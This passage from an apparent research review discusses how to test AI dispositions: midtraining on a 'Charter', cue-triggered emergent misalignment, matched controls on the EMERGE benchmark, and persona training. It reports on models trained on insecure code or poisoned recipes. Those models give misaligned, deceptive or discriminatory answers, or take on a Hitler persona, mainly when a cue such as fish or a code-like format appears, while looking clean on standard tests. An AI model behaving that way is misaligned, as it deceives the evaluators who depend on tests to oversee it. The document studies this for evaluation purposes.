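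Both the control and the Charter-trained models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, so the documents added nothing measurable there. On cases that depended on the other two rules, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 19% of the time in the control arm and 53% after training on the Charter documents. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 26% and 37%. GLM's 34-point gain is substantial, but the model still chose wrongly in almost half of these cases. A test limited to the demonstrated rules would have shown neither the benefit of the documents nor its limits.

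Some of the gain came from worked examples in the documents. Replacing the examples that applied the two undemonstrated rules with the same amount of general description reduced the gain in both models. In another test, on Gemma 3 12B, the researchers removed the worked examples for every rule and used only task examples where the motives agreed. The full documents had raised the model's share of Charter choices from 22% to 65%, but the descriptions alone raised it only to 37%.

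In a separate task, the researchers invented a version of Python with eight unusual rules and demonstrated only four of them in training after midtraining. As this later training went on, the models followed the other four rules less often, so training on some rules can apparently weaken a model's use of the rest.

### Less effect under reinforcement learning

The form of the later training also mattered. Baines and colleagues added the weight changes from midtraining to a public chat model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, then trained it on cases where the motives agreed. After training on supervised examples, the model chose the Charter's crew in 40% of the test cases, compared with 20% for the control. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 percentage points, and both models preferred the cheapest crew.

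When the model reasoned in writing, midtraining gave it a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one afterwards. The midtrained model often used the Charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases that appeared only in the midtraining documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

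The baseline is weaker here because the control received 50 million tokens of text and the Charter model 190 million, which could account for some of the remaining gap. Other results are mixed too. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported midtraining effects that lasted through reinforcement learning, while OpenAI researchers cited by Baines and colleagues found that such effects tended to disappear when models learned to reason. Commercial developers may also have better methods than the public ones that Baines and colleagues could copy.

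### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

A model's disposition may hold under unfamiliar wording but fail when a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found this in models with emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow harmful training. For example, training on insecure code can lead a model to give dangerous medical advice. Developers can try to prevent this by mixing harmless examples into the data, which appears to work on the usual test questions.

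In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes. Recipes with fish contained a poisonous ingredient and the others were harmless. The researchers then asked the model pairs of questions that differed mainly in whether they mentioned the sea or fish. The table gives the share of misaligned answers for three of the eight pairs when 20% of the recipes were poisonous.

| Subject of the question | Standard version | Sea or fish version |
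|---|---|---|
| Making money quickly | 0% | 4.3%, in the maritime industry |
| Guests for a dinner party | 0% | 1.4%, at a seafood dinner |
| Boredom on a trip | 0% | 8.7%, on a fishing trip |

The researchers selected these three pairs for display, so they do not show the average effect. But the standard questions produced no misaligned answers at any mixture tested, so a developer who used only those questions would have concluded that the harmless recipes had solved the problem.

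In a larger experiment, the researchers trained three models on each mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the models the same eight questions with and without a standing instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string (text inside quotation marks in a program). They took 100 answers to each question. The table gives the share of answers that were misaligned.

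| Training data | GPT-4o, standard | GPT-4o, code-like format | GPT-4.1, standard | GPT-4.1, code-like format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o without this training gave no misaligned answers in the code-like format, so the format alone did not cause the misalignment. Cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data barely reduced GPT-4o's misaligned answers when the cue was present.

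Another experiment included a better-matched baseline. The researchers trained some copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, and others on secure code. Both groups gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the prompt described the questions as material for a class, the insecure-code group gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while the secure-code group still gave almost none. The effect therefore required both training on insecure code and the mention of a class. It was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

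### Why random paraphrases would miss it

A faithful paraphrase keeps a question's subject and the requested answer format. It would not move a question about making money to the maritime industry or add a request to answer as a Python string. A tester could therefore collect thousands of good paraphrases without including either cue.

Looser rewording would help only a little. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 happens to contain the cue, and the model misbehaves 22.3% of the time when it does. In 5,000 prompts, the tester should expect

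5,000 × 0.001 × 0.223 ≈ 1.1

misaligned answers from this cause, and could easily dismiss one odd answer as a scoring mistake. If the tester deliberately puts the cue in half of 100 prompts, the expected number is 11.

Tests of a disposition can therefore use a wider range of changes than tests of whether answers stay the same. For example, a prompt asking how to earn money can be changed to ask how to earn money in shipping. Good advice differs between the two, so the answer should change, but neither answer should recommend a crime. The tester has to write down what the disposition requires in both versions and score the answers against that.

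Cues should come from the training data. A developer can list the data's distinctive topics, formats, roles and standing instructions, and combine them with ordinary questions in matched pairs. This is harder for a tester who does not know which examples were harmful. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that such a tester would guess the right cues, and think it impractical to try them all. They suggest broader tests, or tools that use the structure of the training data to search for unintended behaviour.

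The cues that trigger a behaviour may also do so for reasons that have little to do with their meaning. The researchers tested several methods, including inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes unwanted behaviour seem expected, so that the model will not adopt it elsewhere. They tried this with data that had taught GPT-4.1 to identify as Adolf Hitler, using an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a standing instruction at test time, most of the models almost never identified as Hitler. With the original instruction, they nearly always did, and an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the persona in many cases. Results varied greatly between seeds, with rates from 0% to about 90% for one loosely similar instruction.

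Dubiński and colleagues still think the interventions may be worth using. Mixing in harmless data, training on it afterwards and inoculation prompting often removed misbehaviour on ordinary prompts and reduced it when a cue was present. For example, they took GPT-4o models already trained on insecure code and trained them on 10,000 harmless conversations. Afterwards, only 0.41% of answers in the code-like format were misaligned, though that was about ten times the rate on standard prompts. The experiments were small and used supervised fine-tuning, so they do not show how common such hidden behaviour is in commercial models.

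### Matched controls for emergent misalignment

Even without cues, the eight standard questions can miss a change in disposition. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) replaced them with EMERGE, a benchmark of 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and excluded test items on the same subjects as the training data.

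After training on insecure code, the models averaged a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight standard questions, although EMERGE found that discrimination increased. Training on wrong answers to mathematics questions also left the standard rate at 0.00 but increased deception. The standard rate tracked the overall amount of change fairly well but was much less informative about which behaviours had changed.

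For 12 of the datasets, the researchers trained a matched control on the same prompts with good answers in place of the harmful ones. Both models in each pair used the same settings and seed, so only the answers differed.

They measured each change as a share of the room for deterioration. If r is the rate of the bad behaviour,

shift = (r<sub>after</sub> − r<sub>before</sub>) / (1 − r<sub>before</sub>).

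A rise from 50% to 75% is a shift of 0.5, because it is half the distance from 50% to 100%. The table gives the average shifts for four behaviours that judges scored against a reference answer or known fact.

| Behaviour | Trained on harmful answers | Matched control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (false statements) | +0.254 | +0.029 | 0.225 |
| Sycophancy | +0.127 | 0.000 | 0.127 |
| Deception | +0.429 | −0.114 | 0.543 |
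| Discrimination | +0.236 | −0.007 | 0.243 |

Three of the four controls barely changed. In the fourth, deception fell, so training on good answers seems to have made the models somewhat more honest. The average change across the four controls, −0.023, obscures this drop. Harmful training produced a shift of 0.429 relative to the original model but 0.543 relative to the matched control, so comparing only with the original model understates the effect of the harmful answers.

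This fall in deception is less certain than it looks. The original models were already deceptive on about 54% of these items on average, so a shift of −0.114 is a fall of only about 5 percentage points. The formula also magnifies falls from a high starting rate. A fall from 70% to 40% is a shift of −1.0, whereas a rise from 70% cannot exceed +1.0. The two model judges agreed poorly with human labels on deception, with kappas of 0.44 and 0.36. Each model was also trained only once per dataset.

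The controls also help to rule out a loss of ability as the cause of the shifts. Models trained on harmful answers lost an average of 1.36 points on general benchmarks, while their controls gained 0.14. The researchers judged this difference too small to be the explanation.

A developer who reports that a disposition survived harmful training should first show that the training changed the model. Qwen3.8-27B had an average shift of only 0.001 across all behaviours and datasets, but the training had apparently failed to change it, perhaps because much of the model's unusual architecture was left untouched. It showed no increase in sycophancy after training on sycophantic answers, or in hallucination after training on false ones, while the other models mostly showed large increases in these behaviours. Its small average shift is therefore weak evidence that it resists emergent misalignment.

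### Character training against simpler methods

Tests of desirable character need similar comparisons. Maiya and colleagues train a model to adopt a persona in two stages. In the first, distillation, a larger model answers prompts in character using a written description of the persona, and the smaller model learns to prefer those answers to its own. In the second, which they call introspection, the smaller model writes 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, then trains on them.

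They compared the full method with three alternatives: distillation alone, a system prompt describing the persona, and steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes. They gave the models 500 prompts and added one of eight instructions to stop role-playing. They then used a classifier, a small model trained to recognise the 11 personas, to predict the persona from each response.

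Personas created by system prompts were the easiest to break. Steering held up well in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but poorly in Qwen 2.5 7B. The full method did best on average and improved on distillation alone.

In another test, the original model answered a question in its ordinary style, and a trained model then continued the conversation. The first two rows of the table give the classifier's F1 score, which combines how often its persona labels are correct with the share of each persona's responses it identifies. A perfect score is 1. The other rows show how often a model judge found the full method's responses more coherent than a competing method's.

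| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona recognised, distillation alone | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona recognised, full method | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than system prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| More coherent than steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |
| More coherent than distillation alone | 77% | 75% | 88% |

The full method leads in every comparison, although the 57% for Gemma is close enough to an even split to be chance. These results support using it to give a model a persistent manner. They are weaker evidence about values, because the classifier can recognise a sarcastic or poetic response from its tone, whatever the model decided. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks where to buy steroids, and the original model and five personas all decline to help, each in a different tone.

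Some of the personas could support a better test. The "flourishing" persona tells hard truths for the good of humanity, while the "loving" persona validates feelings and offers support. These aims would conflict if a user wanted praise for a dangerous plan. If the two models gave different advice under many wordings, including attempts to break the persona, that would be evidence that they differ in priorities as well as style.

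Maiya and colleagues tested preferences indirectly. They named two traits, told the model to adopt one without revealing which, and had a judge infer the choice from its response. The three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving persona, so different starting models had moved towards the same character. This method doesn't rely on a model's description of itself, but the traits were words such as "pedantic" and "supportive", which mostly describe manner.

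Another weakness is that GLM 4.5 Air wrote the distillation answers and also judged the traits and coherence, so it may have favoured responses that resembled its own. The researchers acknowledge that model-based judging may introduce bias and circularity, and recommend human raters and other judges.

The full method's advantage over distillation alone also has more than one possible cause. The method added 12,000 transcripts about the model's character, so part of the gain might come from more training on the model's own text, whatever its topic. A placebo arm trained on the same number of transcripts about other topics could separate the two causes, but no such arm was included.

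In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) measured how much hostile persona instructions worsened Gemma-2-27B's ethical score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score worsened by 0.175 without training, 0.168 after training with random rewards and 0.030 after training with rewards for moral reasoning. But the model rewarded for moral reasoning was less accurate on a separate set of ethics questions, at about 67% compared with 78% for the untrained model. Singh found almost no unreadable answers in a similar comparison, so the lower accuracy probably reflects changed judgements.
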